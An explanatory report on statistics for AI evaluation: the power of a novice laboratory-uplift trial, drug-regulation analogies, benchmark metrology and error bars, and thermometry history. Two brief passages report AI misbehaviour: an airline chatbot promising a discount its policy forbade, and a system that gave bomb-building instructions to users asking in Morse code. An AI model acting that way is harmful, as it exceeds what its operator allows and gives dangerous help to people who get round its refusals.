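A result of "no significant difference" means little without knowing how large a difference the trial could detect. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with language models. If those had been the true rates, a trial with 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of finding a significant difference. This chance, called the trial's power, falls when successes are rare.

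The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if language models make no difference. A probability below 5% would have counted as significant. The internet group had five completions, and the language-model group had four out of 77. To reach significance, the language-model group would have needed thirteen, or 2.6 times the internet group's rate. Thirteen completions would have given a probability of 4.1%, while twelve would have given 6.4%.

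A trial can reliably detect an effect only if the true effect is larger than this minimum, because chance can push the count either way. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, the true rate with language models would have to be about 22%, more than three times as high, for an 80% chance of a significant result, and about 25%, nearly four times as high, for a 90% chance.

Hong and colleagues report 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Tripled odds correspond to a completion rate of 17.4%, or 13 to 14 people out of 77, which barely reaches the threshold. With Fisher's test, the power to detect a tripling would be closer to 60%, so their figures are somewhat high.

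To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold effect on the core tasks, researchers would need about 1,300 people in each group, 17 times as many as took part. A trial of that size would be near the upper end of Phase 3, and every participant would have to spend eight weeks in a laboratory.

The result is therefore compatible with a worrying effect. The 95% interval for the main outcome runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.62 times that rate. Of 1,000 novices attempting the core tasks, about 66 would finish with the internet alone, and the data do not rule out about 170 finishing with a language model.

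To support a safety claim, researchers would have to set the largest acceptable increase in advance and show that the whole interval lies below it. Drug researchers use this method in non-inferiority trials to show that a treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. Hong and colleagues' data would not meet a limit of 1.5 times, even though the language-model group had fewer completions.

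Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the trial's language-model group to complete the core tasks. Four of the 77 participants in that group did, which gives an upper limit of about 13% for the completion rate. The forecast was therefore much too high for novices with those models and eight weeks.

That limit applies to the average for a group of mostly undergraduate volunteers. It is not an upper bound on capability, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Their study also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project.

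### A medicine that keeps changing

The treatment changed during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

Companies generally can't change a drug's formulation, labeling or strength without approval, according to the FDA's *Step 5*, a guide to monitoring after release. A Phase 3 trial lasts one to four years. If an AI developer replaced its model every four months, a three-year trial of the first version would end just as the developer was releasing the tenth.

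DIA Global Forum rejects the idea that AI changes too fast for randomized trials, and recommends adaptive designs that allow for updates without losing statistical rigor. For example, researchers could keep an internet-only group running and assign some new participants to each new model. This would keep the comparisons fair, but it would divide the participants among more groups, and Hong and colleagues had too few participants even with two groups.

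The FDA lets makers of generic drugs run smaller, cheaper studies showing that the generic is equivalent to the original, instead of repeating the clinical trials. An AI developer could similarly rely on an old trial if quick tests showed that a new version was no more capable of the dangerous task. This would suit minor updates. It would not help with a model that scores higher than its predecessor, and developers usually release new models because they are more capable.

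A third approach is to assess the system repeatedly, as hospitals do with staff. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes a proposal for medical AI based on the training of clinicians, with structured evaluation, supervised use and regular recertification. A developer of a general model could combine this with a phased release, giving a new version to a few hundred vetted users, then to thousands, then to everyone, and stopping if monitoring revealed harm. A popular model can have more conversations in a day than a drug trial has patients, so common harms might show up within days.

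Monitoring works much less well for a catastrophe, or for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. Those cases depend on tests before release, where the timetables for AI and drugs differ most. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026 that developers submit their most advanced models to a standards body up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The FDA takes up to 30 days just to decide whether a company may begin testing a drug on people. Thirty days is enough time for automated tests and some red-teaming, but not for eight weeks of laboratory work.

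Trials could still make those quick tests more informative. Researchers could run a large trial every year or two with several models of different ability, and estimate how much more novices achieve with models that score higher on benchmarks. Testers could then apply that estimate to each new release. Researchers would need another trial once models scored well above those in the last one.

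## Benchmarks treated as measuring instruments

Anyone who relies on a quick test instead of an eight-week trial has to know whether a higher score reflects a more capable model. If a new model beats its predecessor by 3 points on a biology benchmark, it may be more capable, or the questions may have happened to suit it. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, all at Google, looked to the science of measurement for a way to tell the difference. Their paper, *Metrology for AI* (2019), is the oldest of the five proposals and has no stages. It argues that a benchmark is a measuring instrument. Researchers in other sciences, they wrote, report a mass or a length together with the characteristics of the instrument they used. AI researchers often compared two systems on a benchmark without reporting whether it could detect such a small difference.

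### What to report about an instrument

A meterstick can't show which of two sheets of paper is thicker because it lacks the resolution. A micrometer can register a hundredth of a millimeter, but a cheap one may give a different reading each time, so its precision is low. Welty and colleagues took "resolution," "precision" and other terms from metrology. The right-hand column below applies them to language models.

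| Characteristic | Definition | For a language-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement procedure | A description detailed enough for someone else to make the measurement | The questions, prompt, tools, settings, model version and grading |
| Precision | How closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under stated conditions | The spread of scores over several runs |
| Repeatability | Precision over a short time, with the same operator, equipment and surroundings | The same team runs the same test again |
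| Reproducibility | Precision when the operator, equipment, surroundings or time change | Another team runs the test, perhaps a year later |
| Resolution | The smallest change that makes a perceptible difference to the reading | The smallest gap between two models that the benchmark can detect |

On a strict view, changing the procedure creates a new instrument. Two laboratories that ask a model the same questions with different prompts are therefore using different instruments and shouldn't expect the same reading.

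The table omits accuracy because accuracy means closeness to the true value, which metrologists treat as unknowable. Welty and colleagues therefore borrow the idea of validity from psychology. Nobody knows the true value of a model's mathematical ability, which is what evaluators want to measure, even though a mathematics benchmark has right answers.

### What 13 people thought of 353 word pairs

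Their worked example is WS353, a benchmark from the early 2000s that tests whether a program can judge how similar two words are. It has 353 word pairs, such as "computer" and "keyboard". Between 13 and 16 people rated each pair from 0 to 10, and the benchmark uses the mean of their ratings. Researchers usually score a program by the rank correlation between its ratings and these means. The score is 1 if the program puts the pairs in the same order as people, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. More than 1,500 publications had cited WS353 by 2019.

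The people who rated the word pairs in WS353 often disagreed. The standard deviation of the ratings for a pair averaged 1.7 points, so if a pair had a mean of 5, most people would have rated it between 3.3 and 6.7. For "precedent" and "antecedent", the ratings ran from 0 to 9.5. Welty and colleagues call WS353 a low-precision instrument. They calculate that 95% of the pairs are statistically equivalent to the nearest 10% of the list. They say this makes the ranking "nearly meaningless" and any improvement of one system over another accidental.

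That conclusion is too strong. The 1.7 points are the standard deviation of individual ratings, but researchers score programs against the mean of at least 13 ratings. The standard error of a mean, its typical distance from the mean that a very large number of raters would give, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings. For 13 ratings, it is 1.7/√13, or about 0.5 points.

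Paritosh himself later helped correct this. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, call the reliability of single ratings "the incorrect unit of analysis" for a benchmark built on averages. If *r* is the reliability of one rating, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of the mean of *k* ratings is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For WS353, the reliability is 0.59 for a single rating and 0.95 for the mean of 13. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) similarly estimates that about 12 raters were enough to make the original ratings reliable.

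A list can also have many pairs slightly out of place and still be in roughly the right order. If every pair in WS353 were 35 places (about ten percent of the list) from its correct position, the rank correlation with the correct order would still be about 0.94.

### Asking new people

To measure reproducibility, Welty and colleagues collected the ratings again through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They used the original instructions and again gathered 13 ratings for each pair, this time from 50 people. The new raters disagreed more with one another, with an average standard deviation of 2.06 points. The rank correlation between the old and new means was 0.87.

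Some of the changes had an obvious cause. The mean for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. Yasser Arafat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1994 and died in 2004, so the original raters knew him as a living politician, and many of the later ones may hardly have known him. Later raters also disagreed with each other much more about "Maradona" and "football". The mean for "king" and "cabbage" stayed at 0.23.

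Repeating the original test the next day with similar people would not have revealed this. A benchmark can be highly repeatable and still go out of date, which is a reason to record when people wrote its answers.

### The smallest difference between two word pairs

Welty and colleagues built a second test to find the resolution of WS353. In each of 200 comparisons, 13 people judged which of two word pairs was more similar, or whether the two were equally similar. The researchers then checked how often the verdict matched the original ratings.

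In WS353, the similarity scores for "computer" and "keyboard" and for "planet" and "sun" differ by 0.4 points, and 80% of people called the pairs equally similar. "Baseball" and "season" score 3.09 points higher than "media" and "gain", and 92% of people agreed that the baseball pair was more similar. The two tests agreed 95% of the time when scores differed by at least 1.8 points, so Welty and colleagues give the resolution of WS353 as 1.8 points at 95% agreement.

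They then count how many differences the instrument can resolve. There are 61,425 differences between the word pairs, and they write that "less than half of them, 33,359," are above 1.8. But 33,359 is 54% of 61,425, so WS353 resolves a small majority of the comparisons.

A bigger difficulty is that the 1.8-point resolution applies to comparing two word pairs, but researchers use WS353 to compare two programs. A score based on hundreds of pairs can detect much finer differences than a single pair can. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads only to the nearest kilogram can still show that two groups of several hundred people differ by half a kilogram on average. Welty and colleagues admit that it is "not immediately clear" how to use the resolution figure.

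### Were the four programs really indistinguishable?

The paper discusses four programs that Halawi and colleagues compared in 2012. The published scores showed the two new methods, CLEAR and CLEAR+TSA, ahead of the older ones.

| Program | Published score | Average correlation with a single rater | Score in the first reproduction | Score in the second reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | 0.739 | 0.498 | 0.643 | 0.563 |
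| TSA | 0.784 | 0.519 | 0.706 | 0.635 |
| CLEAR | 0.810 | 0.544 | 0.715 | 0.642 |
| CLEAR+TSA | 0.841 | 0.562 | 0.748 | 0.670 |

Welty and colleagues compared each program with each rater separately instead of with the raters' mean. The correlations varied widely. CLEAR+TSA, for example, had a correlation of 0.293 with one rater and 0.703 with another. They also ran a t-test on every pair of programs. The p-values, or probabilities of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two programs were equally good, ranged from 0.19 to 0.72, all well above 0.05. They concluded that WS353 cannot measure the difference between the four programs.

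The published figures match a t-test for two independent groups of 13 raters. But all four programs were compared with the same people's ratings, so the groups were not independent. A careless rater would agree poorly with every program, which widens the spread of all four sets of results without showing which program is better. A paired test avoids this by taking the difference between two programs for each rater and checking whether those differences are reliably above zero.

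How much this helps depends on how strongly raters' agreement with one program correlates with their agreement with another. Welty and colleagues don't report that correlation. Based on the spreads they do report, the gap between ESA and CLEAR+TSA would be significant if the correlation were above about 0.63. A correlation that high seems likely, since the four programs attempt the same task and a careless rater would agree less with all of them. The gap between CLEAR and CLEAR+TSA would be significant only if the correlation were above about 0.97.

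The reproductions support the same conclusion. Each used a new set of ratings, and both ranked the four programs in the original order. If the programs were equally good and only disagreement among raters separated them, the chance of both reproductions matching that order would be 1 in 576. The gap between the best and worst programs also barely changed, from 0.102 in the original to 0.105 and 0.107 in the reproductions.

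Welty and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking held, but they find it troubling that the worst program on the original ratings scored higher than the best program on the second reproduction. This shouldn't cast much doubt on the ranking, because all four scores fell together. Two thermometers can read several degrees apart and still show the same room as warmer. But the drop does show that nobody should compare scores from different versions of a benchmark.

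All three sets of ratings used the same words, so their agreement can't show that the programs would rank in the same order on other words. A standard approximation for rank correlations gives a rough estimate of whether they would, by treating the word pairs as a random sample. If ESA and CLEAR+TSA were equally good, the chance of a gap as wide as theirs would be below 1 in 1,000. The gaps between programs next to each other in the ranking would not be statistically significant. WS353 is therefore probably enough to distinguish the best of the four programs from the worst, but perhaps not the best from the second best.

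Welty and colleagues also rescored the programs using only the differences between word pairs that WS353 could resolve. They expected the programs to move closer together, but the gap between CLEAR and ESA grew from 0.236 to 0.263, and CLEAR was now clearly ahead of CLEAR+TSA. They took the result as further evidence that WS353 can't separate the programs. A simpler explanation is that they had changed the metric from the order of the pairs to the sizes of the differences between them, which by their own definition makes a new instrument. The winner depended on the metric, and WS353 came with no instructions on which one to use.

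### A score of 80% on 200 questions

Many modern benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, so scoring them doesn't depend on raters who might disagree. A model's score still depends partly on chance, because a different set of questions could give a different result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, and aims to estimate how the model would score on the whole pool.

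If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the model's score on the whole pool of questions is probably between about 74% and 86%.

The difference between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If each model answers a different set of 200 questions and scores around 80%, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or 4 points. An observed gap must then reach 7.8 points to be significant at the 5% level. As with the trial on laboratory novices, the true gap must be larger, about 11.2 points, to give an 80% chance of a significant result.

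Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends giving both models the same questions and comparing their results on each one. This is the paired test that the WS353 analysis lacked. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. If the two models' results correlate at 0.5, the smallest significant gap falls to 5.5 points, and the gap that testers have an 80% chance of detecting falls to 7.9 points.

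| Questions | Standard error of one score | Smallest significant gap, separate questions | True gap detected 80% of the time, separate questions | True gap detected 80% of the time, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

All the figures except the number of questions are in percentage points. They are calculated for scores near 80%, with an assumed correlation of 0.5 in the last column.

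Summary scores alone can't show whether a gap is significant in a paired test. Suppose model A gets 160 of 200 questions right and model B gets 170. If B got 12 questions right that A missed, and A got 2 right that B missed, the p-value is about 0.01. If those counts were 30 and 20, the gap would still be 5 percentage points, but the p-value would be about 0.2. Readers can't tell these cases apart if developers publish only the two percentages.

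The simple formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the standard error on DROP was 1.34 points after allowing for the groups, about three times the 0.44 from the simple formula. This made the test about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. Meta's Llama 3 report was unusual in giving error bars, but Miller thinks those for its reading tests were probably too narrow.

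Asking each question several times also helps, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition soon stops helping because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions were chosen. Miller warns against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to reduce the variation between answers, since this can change the average score and may even increase the uncertainty.

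### When there are few questions

Miller's calculations suggest that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions. Writing that many is cheap for school mathematics but not for expert work. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite a set of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label, and FrontierMath, which has about 300 problems from more than 60 mathematicians.

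The usual error bars are unreliable on small benchmarks. The central limit theorem justifies the usual 95% interval when a benchmark has many questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small benchmarks for which they knew the model's true score. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend two easy replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval.

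Switching from the usual formula to the Wilson interval makes little difference for a model that scores 80% on 200 questions. The interval runs from 73.9% to 85.0% instead of from 74.5% to 85.5%.

The choice of formula matters much more for dangerous-capability evaluations, where testers hope for a score of zero. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/20), which is zero, as if the testers were certain that the model would always fail. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. Its upper end is close to the 15% given by the 3/*n* rule for clean runs of tests, though neither figure is an upper bound on capability.

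### What official guidance asks for

NIST, which is also America's metrology agency, was by 2026 describing benchmarks in much the same terms as Welty and colleagues. In January it asked for comments on draft voluntary guidance for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls such benchmarks "a common measurement instrument". The announcement says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

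A month later, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* reported that evaluators often confuse benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider pool of similar questions. If a model gives the same answers every time and gets 160 of 200 right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. The 2.8-point standard error applies only to its generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which is what a buyer choosing a model for new work needs to know.

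NIST also demonstrates a method that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method often gives narrower error bars, but it relies on more assumptions about the data. It can also reveal problems with the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to the difficulties estimated from the models' answers. The labels may be wrong, or different questions may be hard for people and for models.

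In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance for independent evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. Under the guidance, evaluators should report standard errors or intervals, run several trials of each question and, where possible, calculate in advance how many questions they need. They should also record the model version, provider, prompts and settings, which amounts to Welty and colleagues' measurement procedure.

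Disagreement between raters is still a problem when a language model grades the answers, because the model may disagree with people or with other models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking such a grader against human judgments on a representative sample, and suggests using several graders and measuring how well they agree.

Even with this guidance, an error bar does not cover every source of error. The standard error of 2.8 points excludes any effect of the prompt's wording. If rewording the prompt typically moved a score by 3 points, the combined standard error would be √(2.8² + 3²), or 4.1 points. In its report on ARIA, a pilot evaluation that combines many indicators, NIST lists this kind of calculation ("capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty") among the methods still in development. More statistical analysis would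 not correct a wrong answer key or give the score a unit.

Good elicitation also makes scores less precise when questions are scarce, because some must be set aside for tuning. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. On a 200-question benchmark, that leaves 40 to 60 questions for scoring, which raises the standard error for a model with 80% accuracy from 2.8 percentage points to between 5.2 and 6.3. The network adds that the number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator with 1,000 questions could tune on 200 and score the other 800, with a standard error of 1.4 points.

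## A discipline of model metrology, and measurement without a unit

Welty and colleagues wanted researchers to report how precise their benchmarks are. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate profession, "model metrology", to make and criticize tests. The researchers who study language models usually write the tests themselves.

### From homemade microscopes to a profession

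Galileo built one of the first telescopes in 1609 and found that turning it around let him see small things close up. According to Saxon and colleagues, scientists went on building their own telescopes and microscopes for centuries, until building them took more skill than they had. By the twentieth century, teams of specialists were building the largest telescopes and firms were selling microscopes to consumers. In this comparison, AI evaluation is still at the early seventeenth-century stage, when scientists built their own instruments.

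Saxon and colleagues hope model metrology will develop from an exploratory science into a formal field, and then into a mature engineering discipline. They don't define the borders between these stages. In the history of the microscope, the stages differ mainly in who makes the instrument, which is first the scientist who uses it, then a specialist, and finally a factory. In the mature stage, a company choosing a language model would generate its own benchmark with off-the-shelf software, and would need a metrologist only for unusual problems. Apollo Research's last stage is a field that can support enforceable laws, whereas Saxon and colleagues' last stage is a field whose products people can use without expert help.

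Microscope making became a profession without anyone having to found it, because good microscopes were hard to make and enough people wanted them. Simple benchmarks, by contrast, are still easy to write, although the work that went into FrontierMath suggests this is changing.

The closest existing example is machine translation. Since 2006, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run shared tasks, in which many research groups work on the same problem and organizers compare the results. Some groups submit translations, and others submit metrics, programs that score translations automatically. The organizers check those scores against people's judgments. Every year the organizers add new language pairs and kinds of text, so metric designers soon learn whether their metrics still work.

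WMT is good evidence that a research community can keep its measurements up to date. It is weaker evidence for the final stage, because after two decades the field still needs people who specialize in metrics. Translation is also unusually convenient to evaluate, since any bilingual reader can judge the result.

### A benchmark for one job

Saxon and colleagues want benchmarks to be constrained, dynamic and plug-and-play. A constrained benchmark covers a concrete task for which an expert can state the limits of acceptable behavior. A dynamic one generates new test cases each time, so a model can't have memorized them. A plug-and-play one is easy for customers to run with their own models and rules.

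Their example is a customer service chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot promised a passenger a bereavement discount that the airline's policy didn't allow. To catch such mistakes, a developer could list the policy's rules and have a second language model play difficult customers, such as a child pulling a prank, a panicked traveler or someone angling for a discount. A program would then check the chatbot's replies against the rules.

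(Saxon and colleagues presume that the chatbot used a GPT model, and contrast its failure with GPT-3.5's high scores on general benchmarks. But the passenger consulted it in November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so this is doubtful. The case is a good illustration of what to test, but poor evidence about those benchmarks.)

If the chatbot issues refunds through the airline's software, a program can compare each refund with the policy. Written replies are harder to check, because a person or another language model has to decide whether a sentence like "I'm sure we can sort something out" is a promise. Saxon and colleagues are wary of using language models as judges because different models give substantially different verdicts.

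Fresh questions also make comparisons less precise, because a paired test requires both models to answer the same questions. Testers can give two models the same fresh set, but a model released next month will get a different one. The paper concedes that generating new cases doesn't prevent a benchmark from going stale either, because developers can learn to exploit the quirks of the software that generates them.

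### Abandoning general capabilities or bounding them

The paper's most radical advice is to abandon general metrics when deciding whether to deploy a model. Saxon and colleagues think nobody can define a general capability, such as reasoning, precisely enough to test it. A scholar and an answer key would both score 100% on an exam, so a perfect score doesn't show that whatever produced it has a scholar's knowledge.

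They also describe the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In a laboratory puzzle, wrasses had to work out which of two kinds of food to eat first. They learned the best order faster than chimpanzees, orangutans and one researcher's four-year-old daughter. The puzzle resembles what wrasses do every day on the reef, where they treat visiting fish differently from the fish they clean regularly. A general intelligence test would have missed this ability, and someone building a robot wrasse would not need one.

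Apollo Research, by contrast, wanted an upper bound on capability. The disagreement is partly due to different users needing different information. An airline chooses its chatbot's instructions and tools, and wants to know how the system will perform with them. A government worried about weapons can't choose how an attacker will use a model, so it needs to know the most the model could do.

A bound can be general across tasks and across elicitation methods, and evaluators could narrow the tasks without narrowing the methods. A virologist could define one laboratory procedure as narrowly as an airline defines its refund policy, but testers would still have to show that no prompt, tool or further training enables the model to complete it. If a second language model generates 1,000 attacks and they all fail, the testers learn only about the kinds of attack that the second model can produce.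 Constrained benchmarks would therefore make dangerous-capability evaluations clearer, but they wouldn't provide Apollo's bound.

*Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, acknowledges that current tests can't rule out that a system has a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to users who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

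### Precision and safety margins

The *Singapore Consensus* has a short passage on metrology for AI risk, which cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. It says that current methods generally lack standardization, repeatability and precision, and often have poor validity. Its main addition is the practical argument that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards to any model that can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. If the standard error of the score is 6 points, the developer has to add them at a score of about 40% to be 95% confident that the true figure isn't above 50%. With a standard error of 2 points, it could wait until about 47%. Using the less precise test, the developer would therefore restrict every model that scored between 40% and 47%, including many that were below the threshold.

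Developers thus have a commercial reason to pay for precision, but a smaller standard error doesn't correct for weak elicitation. If a better prompt would add 15 points, the margin has to be at least 15 points, no matter how many times they run the old prompt.

The statement also discusses insurers' methods for estimating risk, which work well for damage that has a price but can miss risks that come from several causes interacting. Insurers can also learn from past claims, which testers of rare catastrophes can't do.

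### What a chain of calibrations would need

A kilogram of apples weighs the same in every shop because inspectors test the scales with known weights. A laboratory compares those weights with better ones, and the comparisons continue up to a national institute that works from the definition of the kilogram. This chain makes the scale's reading traceable. Traceability requires an agreed unit and reference standards that carry the unit from one laboratory to the next. Each comparison adds some uncertainty, which the laboratories record.

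AI evaluators have no comparable chain for capabilities. A benchmark score is the percentage of that benchmark's questions answered correctly, so scores of 80% on two different tests do not necessarily indicate the same level of capability.

A chain of tests for skill in a biology laboratory could run from a developer's quick quiz to a longer test at a government institute, and then to a trial with human novices. If the quiz predicted the longer test with a standard error of 4 points, and the longer test predicted the trial with a standard error of 6 points, the quiz would predict the trial with a standard error of √(4² + 6²), or about 7 points, provided that the errors were independent. Testers would have to measure both errors, and measure them again as models changed. Even then, the trial wouldn't supply a unit, because its result would depend on which novices took part.

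The lack of a unit limits what people can do with the numbers. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies a standard classification of scales to AI. A leaderboard is an ordinal scale, which puts models in order without showing how far apart they are. Celsius is an interval scale, with equal degrees but an arbitrary zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C (in Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50). Energy use is measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model took twice as much energy to train as another.

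A model that scores 80% on a benchmark isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 40%, even though percentages look like a ratio scale because they start at zero. A rise from 40% to 50% may also take a larger or smaller gain in ability than a rise from 80% to 90%.

For general capability, even the order can break down. Perrier points out that a model may be better at some tasks and worse at others. In an invented example, three models take three tests:

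| Model | Coding | Biology | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 60% |

Suppose models A, B and C each average 60% across tests in three subjects. A beats B on two of the tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Anyone who ranks them has to decide how much each subject matters for the intended use, which supports the case for constrained benchmarks.

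### Thermometers before there was a standard of temperature

Temperature once lacked a common standard too. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". The quotation appears in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a 2004 book by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang. The book reconstructs how scientists solved the problem.

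Early thermometer makers needed fixed points, meaning phenomena that always happen at the same temperature, that they could all mark on their thermometers. Candidates included the greatest summer heat, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a person could bear to keep a hand in. But to show that any of these was fixed, people seemed to need a thermometer that already worked.

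The people who first measured temperature began with the sense of touch, which is crude but can tell hot water from cold. That was enough to justify using a thermoscope, an unnumbered tube containing fluid that expands when warmed. The thermoscope could show whether melting ice always brought the fluid to the same mark. With two reliable marks, a maker could add a numerical scale.

The thermoscope could also correct the sense of touch that people had relied on to justify it. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope shows that the water has one temperature. Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration," in which people start from an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then revise their original beliefs.

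Boiling water turned out to be difficult to use as a fixed point. Its boiling temperature depends on air pressure, so a committee that the Royal Society in London formed in 1776 recommended a standard pressure. It also depends on the vessel. The chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100.0°C in metal and 101.2°C in glass. Jean-André De Luc, a member of the committee, thought that dissolved air was interfering, and spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove it. The purified water reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled.

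Henry Cavendish, who was on the same committee, recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead. This worked well, although the two men disagreed about why. An experiment in 1842 finally confirmed that steam stays close to 100°C even when the water beneath it is above 105°C. In the 1880s John Aitken found that steam could cool below its usual temperature without condensing if the air contained no dust, which meant that the steam point had been reliable because ordinary air is dusty.

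### Agreement among thermometers

Two fixed points do not determine the temperatures between them. Thermometers containing different liquids agreed at 0°C and 100°C because their makers had marked them that way, but according to NYU, when mercury read 50°C, alcohol read 44°C and water read 26°C. Scientists could not find out which liquid expanded evenly without already knowing the true temperature.

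Henri Victor Regnault found a way around this in the 1840s. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree with each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) reports that mercury thermometers made of different glass diverged by more than 5°C at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of each other even when the air in them differed in density. Regnault chose air because it was more consistent than mercury, though he hadn't proved that its readings were correct.

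Theory later provided a stronger reason. William Thomson defined a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular substance, and according to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, his experiments with James Joule showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with that scale in practice.

Evaluators could apply Regnault's test now by having two teams write a biology test from the same specification, giving both tests to the same models, and checking whether the scores agree. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the specification doesn't define a single quantity. Saxon and colleagues report that different mathematics tests correlate usefully, but that the evidence connecting benchmarks in other areas is weak.

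Two tests can agree with each other and still measure the wrong quantity, such as familiarity with exam questions. Thermometry had a similar difficulty when the potter Josiah Wedgwood used the shrinkage of clay pieces to measure the heat of kilns, which was far beyond the range of mercury thermometers. His critics used other methods, but NYU quotes Chang as saying these were just as poorly established as Wedgwood's. Their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Evaluators will be in this position with models that surpass human experts, because no trusted instrument measures ability at that level.

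### Candidates for a fixed point in AI

The ends of a benchmark's scale are the simplest candidates for fixed points. On a four-choice exam, a model that guesses at random will average 25% and a perfect one will score 100%, whoever runs the test. These points are stable, but they are the same for a four-choice primary school quiz as for a four-choice doctoral exam, so they don't help anyone compare scores between the two.

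Human performance is another possible fixed point. It resembles two early ones for thermometers, Newton's blood heat and Fahrenheit's healthy body temperature, which are roughly stable but vary from person to person. Human performance varies much more. New raters gave noticeably different similarity scores to the word pairs in WS353, and novices with internet access may do better each year as the internet improves. A human baseline is probably good enough to show that a model is far above or below a particular group of people, but not to fix a scale.

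The most promising candidate is a frozen model whose files anyone can download. Every laboratory could run it alongside the model under test. If the agreed score for the frozen model were 68% and one laboratory got 62%, that laboratory would know that something in its setup was lowering the score. The frozen model would be a reference standard, like a calibrated weight, and would help laboratories reproduce each other's results.

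It would also have limits. A newer model that reacts differently to the same prompt might not lose the same 6 points. If the test questions leaked into the new model's training data, the frozen model would still score 68%, so the tester would not notice. New models would also soon be so much better that the reference was near the bottom of the scale. Someone would then have to choose a new reference and test it alongside the old one to connect the scales.

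Regnault's test relies on a principle that Chang calls "single value", which holds that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. A model's score changes with its prompt and tools. Evaluators can count these as part of the situation, but then they measure only one configuration, and people who worry about misuse want to know about all of them. The best result anyone could get from the model is also a single value, but a test shows only that this value is at least as high as the score, as if a thermometer could show only that water was 60°C or hotter.

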